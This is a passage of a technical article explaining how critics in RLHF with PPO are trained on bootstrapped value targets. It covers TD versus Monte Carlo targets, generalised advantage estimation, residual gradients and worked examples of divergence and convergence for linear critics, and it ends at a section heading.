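# Bootstrapped value estimates in reinforcement learning from human feedback: self-reference, drift and stabilisation

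## Values, returns and the critic in training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It usually starts from a model that has learned to imitate written demonstrations. People compare that model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to give any answer a single score. Then the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended it to general instructions and produced the InstructGPT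 models.

The score arrives only when the answer is complete, and an answer may run to hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the score doesn't show which tokens helped and which did harm. Many RLHF systems therefore train another network, the critic, to predict from a partial answer how much reward the finished one will earn. The numbers the critic learns from may include its own predictions for later points in the same answer, which is called bootstrapping in reinforcement learning.

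### Four networks

Both OpenAI projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of PPO, which keeps four large networks in memory and trains two of them.

| Network | Output | Weights during this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (the language model in training) | A probability for each possible next token | Change |
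| Critic | Predicted future reward at each point of a response | Change |
| Reward model | One score for a finished response | Fixed |
| Reference model (a copy of the policy from before this stage) | A probability for each possible next token | Fixed |

A fixed reward model gives the policy a steady objective, but the critic has to keep changing because it estimates the reward the current policy will earn, which shifts with each policy update. Besta and colleagues estimate that a critic doubles the training computation. They report that recent systems for training reasoning often drop it, largely to save memory and simplify large-scale generation of responses, though PPO remains in use.

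Early systems initialised the critic from the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues did this and kept the critic's parameters entirely separate from the policy's, because the critic's updates could otherwise partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. InstructGPT's critic also started as a copy of the reward model. Both had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because larger reward models trained less stably and would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO.

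### A response as a series of decisions

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the policy replies "It is Canberra", followed by the special token that marks the end of a response. Call the prompt $x$ and the response tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, where $T = 4$ if each word is one token. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, $(x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. The policy $\pi$ is the language model, which gives each possible next token a probability, $\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$. The action is the choice of a token, and the next state is the current one with that token appended. Unlike a move in a dice game, this step from one state to the next involves no chance once the token is chosen.

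One can also treat the whole response as one action with one reward, which is called a bandit problem in reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT paper describes its set-up as a bandit problem, but its training method also penalises individual tokens and trains a critic, which makes sense only if a response has intermediate states to evaluate.

The policy receives the reward model's score at the last token. The reward model can output a number at every position, but only the final one is used. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, give an example from their reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work. The outputs at the ordinary tokens are nearly all negative, some below −6, while the output at the end-of-sequence token, which the policy receives as its score, is 0.65.

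Each token also carries a penalty for departing from the reference model. In the notation of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, the reward for a token before the last is

$$r_t = -\beta\,\big[\log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big],$$

and the last token receives the same term plus the reward model's score. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty; InstructGPT used 0.02, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used 0.05 in most runs. At 0.05, a token that the policy finds twice as likely as the reference model does costs about 0.035. A token that the policy finds less likely earns a small bonus. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the bracketed terms add up to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so practitioners speak of the KL penalty. Stiennon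 and colleagues give two reasons for it. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind that the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores deserve some trust.

The return from a state is the total reward from there to the end of the response:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T .$$

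The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Language-model training almost always sets it to 1, as both OpenAI projects did. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score applies to the response as a whole, so there is no reason to give early tokens less credit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a token 500 places from the end would receive credit for less than 1 percent of the score. Lambert adds that discounting may return for models whose steps are real actions, such as calling tools or running code.

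### Why the policy update subtracts a baseline

The simplest way to improve a policy is to make each sampled token more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Written as a gradient, for a policy with parameters $\theta$, the update is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is a direction of parameter change that makes $y_t$ more likely, and $G_t$ scales the step.

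This is correct on average but very noisy. For example, if a state has two equally likely next tokens, with returns of 10 and 11, whichever token the policy samples gets a strong push upwards. Over many samples the pushes nearly cancel, because the two probabilities must sum to 1, and a slight preference for the better token remains. But training rarely visits the same half-written answer enough times for this to happen. Subtracting the average return of 10.5 changes the pushes to −0.5 and +0.5, so even a single sample moves the policy in the right direction.

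The number subtracted is the baseline. It may depend on the state, but not on the token under assessment, and under that condition it leaves the expected update unchanged:

$$\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

A poor baseline makes the policy update noisier but does not bias it, because the baseline is only subtracted from the return. A prediction used in place of rewards the policy has yet to collect has no such guarantee, and its errors can bias the update.

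A natural baseline is the value of the state, the return to expect if the current policy finishes the response, $V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t]$. In RLHF this expectation includes the KL penalties still to come as well as the score. The return minus this baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better the chosen token is than the policy's average choice in that state:

$$A^\pi(s_t, y_t) = Q^\pi(s_t, y_t) - V^\pi(s_t),$$

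where $Q^\pi(s_t, y_t)$ is the expected return once the policy has written $y_t$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that weighting the update by the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. Nobody knows the true advantage, though, because nobody knows $V^\pi$. The critic supplies an approximation, written $V$ from here on.

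### Two targets for the critic

The critic learns by regression. Each state in a batch of responses has a value target, and training reduces the squared difference between the critic's prediction and that target. The target can come from two sources.

A Monte Carlo target is the return that the finished response actually earned:

$$\text{target}_t = G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T .$$

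The return contains no predictions. On average it equals the true value, but any one return also depends on the random sampling of every later token.

A one-step temporal-difference (TD) target takes one observed reward and lets the critic's prediction for the next state stand in for everything after it:

$$\text{target}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad V(s_{T+1}) = 0 .$$

The value after the last token is zero because no reward can follow. A TD target varies less than a full return because it does not depend on how the rest of the response turned out, but any error in $V(s_{t+1})$ becomes part of the target.

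In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) gave the first formal results on learning a prediction from a later prediction, and traced the earliest well-known use of the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. Sutton's example is a forecaster who puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50 percent on Monday and at 75 percent on Tuesday. A conventional method waits for Saturday's weather before it corrects Monday's forecast, whereas a temporal-difference (TD) method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made. Sutton argued that TD methods need less memory and learn faster from the same experience.

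The Canberra response shows how far the two targets can differ. The numbers below are invented, with penalties larger than usual to make them visible. The reward model's score is 1.0, $\gamma$ is 1, and each row gives the critic's prediction for the state just before the policy writes that row's token.

| Token | Reward $r_t$ | Critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ | Monte Carlo target | TD target | TD error |
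|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| is | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Canberra | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| (end) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.1 |

In the first row, the Monte Carlo target is the sum of all the rewards in the response, −0.1 + 0.0 − 0.2 + 1.0 = 0.7. The TD target for the same state is the first reward, −0.1, plus the critic's next prediction, 0.4, which makes 0.3. The critic had predicted 0.5, so training on the Monte Carlo target would raise its prediction, while training on the TD target would lower it. The two targets are equal only in the last row, where there is no next prediction to add.

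The last column is the TD error, the gap between the TD target and the present prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The TD error $\delta_t$ is also an estimate of the advantage. The state $s_t$ and token $y_t$ fully determine the next state, so $Q^\pi(s_t, y_t)$ is exactly $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$, and $\delta_t$ would equal the advantage if the critic were perfect. Errors in the critic can even give $\delta_t$ the wrong sign.

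### Generalised advantage estimation

Between one observed reward and all of them lie the intermediate choices: two rewards and then a prediction, three rewards and then a prediction, and so on. TD errors make these easy to compute. When consecutive errors are added, the predictions in the middle cancel, so that for example

$$\delta_t + \gamma \delta_{t+1} = r_t - V(s_t) + \gamma\,\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+2})\,\big].$$

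Schulman and colleagues averaged the estimates of every length, giving the estimate built on $k$ rewards a weight proportional to $\lambda^{k-1}$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The average simplifies to a single sum, which they called generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l} .$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is just the first term, the TD error. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus the baseline, $G_t - V(s_t)$. For the token "It" in the table, the estimate is −0.2 at $\lambda = 0$, about +0.17 at $\lambda = 0.95$, and +0.2 at $\lambda = 1$. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

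Adding the critic's prediction to the advantage estimate gives a value target, $V(s_t) + \hat{A}_t$. For "It", this target is 0.3 at $\lambda = 0$ and 0.7 at $\lambda = 1$, matching the TD and Monte Carlo targets in the table, and about 0.67 at $\lambda = 0.95$. So $\lambda$ moves the critic's target between TD and Monte Carlo, just as it moves the advantage estimate. The policy's advantages and the critic's targets can use different values of $\lambda$, written $\lambda_\pi$ for the policy and $\lambda_V$ for the critic.

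### Updating the policy and the critic

With advantages in hand, PPO changes the policy. It compares the probability of each sampled token under the policy as it now stands with the probability under the policy that wrote the response, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$, and maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big).$$

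The clip function holds $\rho_t$ within $\varepsilon$ of 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the InstructGPT setting, the objective gives no further incentive to raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it is 20 percent above its value at sampling time, or to lower that of a token with a negative advantage once it is 20 percent below. Clipping matters only when training takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses, because the ratio starts at exactly 1. InstructGPT split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches and went through them once. Lambert notes that many later runs take a single step per batch, so clipping has no effect and mainly the KL penalty restrains the policy.

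The critic learns from the same responses. Its loss is the squared error

$$\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \text{target}_t\big)^2,$$

averaged over the tokens of the batch, where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters. Implementations differ in the target. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* regresses on the observed return. The GAE code in Lambert's book uses the advantage estimate plus the critic's own prediction, so at any $\lambda_V$ below 1 the critic is learning partly from numbers that it produced itself.

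## How a value target comes to depend on the critic's own predictions

*Start Classifying* (2026), a paper on critics for language models, describes squared-error regression on a bootstrapped target as the typical way to train them. A single update on the simplest such target, the one-step TD target, shows how the target depends on the critic's own predictions.

### One update

Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 for a state and 0.6 for the next one, with no reward in between and $\gamma = 1$. The target is 0.6 and the TD error is +0.2. Training is supposed to raise the first prediction, but the same parameters $\phi$ produced both, so a change to $\phi$ could also close the gap by lowering the second.

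Training software rules this out with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the target as a plain number when computing the gradient:

$$\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \text{stopgrad}\,[\,r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})\,]\big)^2 .$$

With learning rate $\alpha$ (which absorbs a factor of 2), the update is

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\phi V_\phi(s_t).$$

The full gradient would have another term, for the effect of $\phi$ on the target. Omitting that term gives a semi-gradient. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic loss used in popular language-model training libraries such as TRL, VeRL and OpenRLHF. This loss has the same form, with the stop-gradient around $V_\phi(s_t) + \hat{A}_t$.

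The stop-gradient treats the target as a constant only while the gradient is being computed. The update then changes $\phi$, which changes the critic's prediction for $s_{t+1}$. The next target computed for $s_t$ will therefore differ, even if the response and rewards are the same. PPO usually computes its targets once per batch, so they stay fixed until the next batch.

### Why this is not gradient descent on a fixed loss

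In ordinary regression the targets are fixed, so every small enough step lowers the same loss. Each step of bootstrapped training also lowers a squared error, but the target then changes. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) describes the process as taking one gradient step on a loss that contains a second copy of the parameters, resetting that copy to the current parameters, and repeating.

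Perhaps some other, less obvious loss falls throughout. A two-token response is enough to show that there need not be one. Let the reward be 1 at the end, with $\gamma = 1$, and let the critic store a separate number for each state, $V_1$ and $V_2$. The updates are proportional to

$$\Delta V_1 \propto V_2 - V_1, \qquad \Delta V_2 \propto 1 - V_2 .$$

If the updates to $V_1$ and $V_2$ were both gradient descent steps on some loss $L$, the effect of $V_2$ on the first update would equal the effect of $V_1$ on the second, because both would be given by the same mixed second derivative of $L$. But the later prediction, $V_2$, affects the update to $V_1$ with a derivative of 1, while $V_1$ has no effect on the update to $V_2$, so no such $L$ exists.

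Training still works in this case, with $V_2$ going to 1 and $V_1$ following. But the general argument that small steps must eventually settle somewhere no longer applies. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) note in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* that if TD learning converges, it ends at a point where the expected update is zero. They add that theory guarantees convergence only for critics that are linear in their parameters and learn from the current policy's own data.

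Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, extend the theory to two-layer neural networks in the limit of very many neurons, with the policy held fixed. For any frozen target there is a best-fitting network. In real training, the network moves towards this best fit, which itself moves because the network generates the target. Settai and colleagues prove convergence when the pull towards the current best fit is stronger than the best fit's sensitivity to changes in the target. The pull comes from noise and regularisation added to the updates, which also bias the network's final values. Their bound on this bias grows like $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, so it gives no guarantee at $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models.

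### Four tokens and one reward

In a simple example, a response has four tokens, with a reward of 1 at the last token, no reward before it, and $\gamma = 1$. The policy always earns this reward, so the true value of every state is 1. The critic starts at 0.5 everywhere and stores each state's value separately. In each sweep, training computes all the targets from the current predictions and then replaces every prediction with its target.

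| | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ | $V(s_3)$ | $V(s_4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-step target, sweep 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One-step target, sweep 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| One-step target, sweep 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-step target, sweep 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo target, sweep 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The one-step target for $s_3$ in the first sweep is the old prediction for $s_4$, which is still 0.5. The reward's effect moves back one token per sweep, so it would take 500 sweeps to reach the start of a 500-token response. Real training is slower still, because each update moves a prediction only part of the way to its target. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten sweeps on Monte Carlo targets bring $V(s_1)$ to 0.83, while ten on one-step targets bring it to 0.51. Intermediate settings do better than one-step targets on a response this short. At $\lambda_V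 = 0.95$, the first target for $s_1$ is already 0.93.

Before the first sweep, every prediction in the table is wrong by 0.5, yet three of the four TD errors are zero. A zero TD error means that

$$V(s_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}),$$

and with $\gamma = 1$ and no reward before the end this reduces to $V(s_t) = V(s_{t+1})$. Any constant satisfies it. The values could all be 0.5, or 0, or 40, and only the last state, where the target is the reward itself, would reveal a mistake. KL penalties don't change this much. They fix the expected difference between neighbouring values, but one can still add any constant to all of them without disturbing anything before the last token.

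### Errors that spread through shared parameters

A neural critic has no separate entry for each state. It uses one set of parameters for all of them, so an update for state $s$ also moves its prediction for another state $s'$, by approximately

$$\alpha\, \delta\; \nabla_\phi V_\phi(s) \cdot \nabla_\phi V_\phi(s').$$

Updating the critic's value for one state also changes its values for other states $s'$. Without this effect, the critic could not generalise to text it has never seen and would be useless, but $s'$ may be the state that supplies the target. Neighbouring states in a response differ by a single token, so their predictions tend to move together. If an update raises $V(s_t)$ by 0.10 and $V(s_{t+1})$ by 0.09, a gap of 0.20 between the prediction and its target shrinks only to 0.19. If it raised $V(s_{t+1})$ by more than 0.10, the gap would widen, which is how outright divergence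 begins.

Training on one response can also introduce errors into the value targets for another. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 after both "It is Canberra" and "It is Sydney". Training on a Canberra answer that scored 1 raises the first prediction to 0.9 and, because the network represents the two texts similarly, raises the second to 0.8. If the next batch contains a Sydney answer that scored 0, its one-step target for the state "It is" is 0.8, whereas the Monte Carlo target would be 0. This spillover between responses occurs with either kind of target, but only the bootstrapped target carries the error back to earlier states.

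### Consistency and accuracy

A critic is consistent if its TD errors are small on average, and accurate if its predictions are close to the true values. Write $e(s) = V(s) - V^\pi(s)$ for the error at a state. Averaged over the next token, the TD error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_t \mid s_t] = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[e(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] - e(s_t).$$

Reinforcement-learning papers call this quantity, or its negative, the Bellman error. It is a difference between two errors, so errors of the same sign cancel. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compares two predictors that are wrong by exactly 1 everywhere, one always too high and the other too high or too low at random. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first has a Bellman error of 0.01 and the second has an average absolute Bellman error of about 1. The paper also shows that, at this $\gamma$, an average absolute Bellman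 error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

The upper limit on the critic's value error is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the Bellman error, which is infinite at $\gamma = 1$. For text, the length of the response limits the error instead, because the error at a state is then the sum of the average TD errors over the remaining tokens, with the sign reversed. A bias of 0.001 per token, all in one direction, adds up to 0.5 over 500 tokens, yet few people would notice a TD error of 0.001 on a training curve. Explained variance can similarly overstate the critic's accuracy when it is measured against a bootstrapped target.

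Measuring accuracy directly takes more work. Chen and colleagues collected about 5,000 half-finished solutions to roughly 1,000 mathematics problems, had the policy finish each one 20 times, and took the average reward as the reference value. They then trained critics on responses from a frozen policy, starting both networks from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On unseen problems the critics' mean absolute error was 0.169 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 0.161 at $\lambda = 1$. A baseline that ignores the partial solution and predicts the average reward of 40 answers to the same problem scored 0.164. (Twenty samples make a noisy reference, so even a perfect critic could score up to about 0.09.)

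The critics' predictions were close to that average, so they were nearly constant along each response. Such a critic looks consistent at every token except the last. But bootstrapping can't be the whole cause, since the same thing happened at $\lambda = 1$.

### Differentiating through the target

If the missing gradient term is what deprives training of a fixed loss, one could put it back. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, analysed this method, the residual gradient. Its update is

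$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha\, \delta_t\, \big[\nabla_\phi V_\phi(s_t) - \gamma \nabla_\phi V_\phi(s_{t+1})\big],$$

which is true gradient descent on the squared TD error and comes with a convergence guarantee. Baird also showed that it can be very slow. The four-token example makes it easy to see why. Once $V(s_4)$ has reached 1 while $V(s_3)$ is still 0.5, the residual gradient raises $V(s_3)$ and lowers $V(s_4)$ by the same amount, so a prediction that was right gets pulled towards one that was wrong. With separately stored values, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the response length, against the length itself for the semi-gradient. Baird's remedy was a family of methods that combine the two updates, to keep the guarantee and recover most of the speed.

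Random next states create a separate difficulty. Suppose that after "It is" the policy writes "Canberra" or "Sydney" with equal probability, and that the completed answers earn rewards of 1 and 0 respectively. The true values are then 0.5 after "It is", 1 after "Canberra" and 0 after "Sydney".

| Values after "It is", "Canberra", "Sydney" | Squared TD error, choosing the city | Squared TD error, ending | Total |
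|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 0 (true) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The wrong values have the lower loss, and the residual gradient converges to them. The reason is that

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2 + \text{Var}(\delta).$$

With true values, the TD error averages zero but still varies because the choice of city is random. Minimising the squared TD error penalises this variance, which smooths the predictions.

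The right quantity to minimise is $(\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2$. Its gradient is a product of two averages over the next state, so an unbiased estimate needs two independent samples of that state, but ordinary experience supplies only one. This is called the double-sampling problem. The semi-gradient avoids it because its factor $\nabla_\phi V_\phi(s_t)$ doesn't depend on the next state.

Text generation also avoids this problem when the critic scores a state together with a chosen token, $Q(s_t, y_t)$. Appending a known token to a known prefix has only one possible result, so the squared Bellman error for that pair equals the squared error on the single observed step. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) uses this property. A critic that predicts $V(s_t)$ still has the problem, because it must average over the tokens the policy might choose, and that choice is random, as in the example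 of the two cities. A text generator, unlike a robot in the physical world, could sample a second next token from the same prefix, but the critic would then have to evaluate an extra branch at every position.

### An experiment on consistency as a guide

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether low Bellman error goes with accurate values when double sampling is not an issue. They used five simulated robot-control tasks in which both the physics and the expert policy were deterministic. They trained networks to predict the policy's returns by residual gradient, by regression on Monte Carlo returns, and by fitted Q-evaluation, which regresses on one-step targets from a copy of the network that is updated only periodically. They estimated the true values by running the policy.

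On a million steps of the expert's own behaviour, the residual gradient generally had the lowest Bellman error of the three methods and Monte Carlo regression the highest, but the residual gradient's value estimates were typically the least accurate. The gap became much larger on data from a noisy version of the expert. The table gives results for two of the tasks, with value error as a fraction of the average true value. At the noise level shown, half the actions were entirely random.

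| Task and data | Residual gradient: squared Bellman error | Residual gradient: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, expert's own | 2.54 | 0.16 | 37.95 | 0.11 |
| Ant, noisy | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid, expert's own | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noisy | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy Humanoid data, the residual gradient had a Bellman error thousands of times smaller and a value error six times larger. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to missing transitions. The noisy data lack many of the steps the expert would take next, so they don't determine the values there, and a method that can adjust its own targets can set those values to whatever makes the error vanish. Deleting the last token from the four-token example would have the same effect, because any constant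 would then fit perfectly.

RLHF usually trains on complete responses from a recent policy, which is closer to the milder condition. In that condition, the experiment found that Bellman error and value error on the expert's own data rose and fell together for any one training method. A falling TD loss within a run is therefore some evidence that the critic is improving, but a lower TD loss is poor evidence that one critic is better than another trained differently.

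### Why bootstrap at all

The main argument for using the critic's predictions in the target is that they reduce variance. If the policy succeeds half the time from a given state, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a Monte Carlo target is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the next token shifts the chance of success up or down by 0.05, an accurate critic's one-step target is 0.45 or 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05. To match that precision, a Monte Carlo target would have to average 100 responses from the same state, and training seldom has that many.

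Bootstrapping also lets the critic learn before the outcome is known, as in Sutton's weather-forecasting example. This hardly matters for short chat answers, because the score arrives before the critic trains, but it could matter for an agent whose task runs for hours.

Some recent work on language models finds the variance argument weak. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to decide when to use tools, chose Monte Carlo targets because they are unbiased and a reward of 0 or 1 limits their variance to at most 0.25. *Le Critique* (2026) advises against lowering $\lambda$ in language-model training in general, because doing so adds bias, and uses $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the critic. The reduction in variance in the example above also depended on an accurate critic. In the four-token table, the first one-step target for $s_1$ has zero variance but is wrong by 0.5.

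## When the feedback diverges

A critic diverges when its updates keep moving the target further than the prediction, so that the values grow without bound. The classic examples combine bootstrapping, function approximation (shared parameters instead of a separate entry for each state) and off-policy data, a combination that reinforcement-learning researchers call the deadly triad. Off-policy data is harmful because training can then use a state's value in its targets while rarely correcting that value.

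Removing any one of the three ingredients helps. Monte Carlo targets don't depend on the critic, so training becomes ordinary regression. If the critic stores a separate entry for each state, updating one state's value doesn't change the value used in its target. With on-policy data, training corrects each value about as often as it uses that value in a target, which guarantees stability for a linear critic but not for every neural one.

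### Two states and one weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave the standard small example in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997). One state leads to another, every reward is zero, and the critic has a single weight $w$. It predicts $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second, so $w = 0$ gives exactly the right values.

Suppose training only ever updates the first state. The target is $\gamma \cdot 2w$, the TD error is $2\gamma w - w$, and the derivative of the prediction with respect to $w$ is 1. The update is therefore

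$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\,w = \big[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,w .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098. After 100 updates, $w$ is about 11,500 times its starting value, although the true value of both states is zero. Each update raises the second prediction by twice as much as the first, so for any $\gamma$ above 0.5 the target rises faster than the prediction being updated towards it. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth.

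If training also updates the second state and the response ends there, the target is 0, the TD error is $-2w$ and the derivative is 2, so the update changes $w$ by $-4\alpha w$. Each pass through both states multiplies $w$ by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66, so $w$ shrinks towards zero.

On-policy data always includes that second update because, as Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015) explain in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, a policy that enters the highly valued state must also leave it. With small learning rates, training could even skip the second state's update on up to about three passes in four without $w$ growing.

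Baird's 1995 paper on residual algorithms gives a larger example, a star of six states in which five lead to the sixth. If training samples all six states equally often, the weights can grow to infinity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this with TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, which also bootstrapped and used a neural network but learned successfully from its own current play.

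### The stability condition for a linear critic

A linear critic describes each state by a list of numbers, its features, and predicts a weighted sum of them. Averaged over the training data, the one-step TD update for such a critic is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(b - A w), \qquad A = \Phi^\top D\,(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi, \qquad b = \Phi^\top D\, r .$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the two-state example |
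|---|---|---|
| $w$ | The critic's weights | One number |
| $\Phi$ | The features, one row per state (unrelated to the parameters $\phi$) | Rows 1 and 2 |
| $D$ | Diagonal matrix of how often training updates each state | 1 and 0, or 1 and 1 |
| $P$ | Probability that the policy moves from the row's state to the column's state | State 1 leads to state 2, which leads to the end |
| $I$ | Identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere | Two by two |
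| $r$ | Average reward on leaving each state | 0 and 0 |

The process can settle only where $Aw = b$. Each update multiplies the distance from that point by $I - \alpha A$, so for a small enough $\alpha$ the distance shrinks when every eigenvalue of $A$ has a positive real part. With a single weight, $A$ is a number and must be positive. It is $1 - 2\gamma = -0.98$ when training updates only the first state, and $5 - 2\gamma = 3.02$ when it updates both.

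For larger critics, Sutton and colleagues use a sufficient condition that involves only the middle matrix, $D(I - \gamma P)$. When $\gamma$ is below 1 and no feature is redundant, training is stable if none of this matrix's columns has a negative sum. The sum for a state $s'$ is

$$d(s') - \gamma \sum_s d(s)\,P(s, s'),$$

where $d(s)$ is the entry of $D$ for state $s$. The first term counts how often training updates the value of $s'$. The second counts how often training uses that value in a target, discounted by $\gamma$. So a linear critic is safe when training updates every value at least as often as it uses it.

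On-policy sampling meets this condition automatically. In a process that never ends, the policy arrives at a state as often as it visits it, so the column sum is $(1-\gamma)\,d(s')$, which is positive. Responses do end, and the first state of each has no predecessor, so visits to a state equal arrivals plus starts. The column sum is then $(1-\gamma)\,d(s')$ plus $\gamma$ times the number of responses that start there. This sum is never negative, even at $\gamma = 1$, and it still gives stability because every response eventually ends.

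Off-policy data can break the balance, because one policy determines how often training visits a state and another determines how often that state appears in the targets. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the matrix stays positive definite, and the updates therefore stable, when the sampling distribution is close enough to the on-policy one. But the margin in the argument is the $(1-\gamma)\,d(s')$ above, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is one percent of the visits. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved a converse, that for any fixed way of sampling two or more states independently of the policy's own path, there is a process on which some linear critic diverges when the discount factor is high enough.

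### What the critic converges to

The main theorem in their paper concerns a fixed policy followed along one endless path, with $\gamma$ below 1, a linear critic without redundant features, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. Under these assumptions TD learning converges with probability one for every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The limit $V_\infty$ satisfies

$$\lVert V_\infty - V^\pi \rVert_D \;\le\; \frac{1 - \lambda\gamma}{1 - \gamma}\; \lVert \Pi V^\pi - V^\pi \rVert_D .$$

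The norm is the root-mean-square error, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. $\Pi V^\pi$ is the closest that any choice of weights can come to the true values. The fraction is therefore the most by which bootstrapping can multiply the error of the best possible linear critic. If some choice of weights fits the true values exactly, TD learning finds it at any $\lambda$. A footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with a tighter factor,

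$$\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{\sqrt{(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma-2\lambda\gamma)}} .$$

| $\lambda$ | Original factor at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Tighter factor at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.95 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\gamma = 1$, as in most RLHF, both factors are infinite for every $\lambda$ below 1, so they no longer provide any assurance that the limit is accurate. Convergence still holds, because finite responses have finite returns. Sutton and colleagues credit Sutton's 1988 paper with proving that the average prediction converges in this setting for one-step targets, and Peter Dayan with extending the proof to all $\lambda$ in 1992.

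The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, but in RLHF the policy changes throughout training. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that the theorem applies once a changing policy settles, but that some policies chosen from the critic's predictions never settle.

### A critic that diverges on-policy

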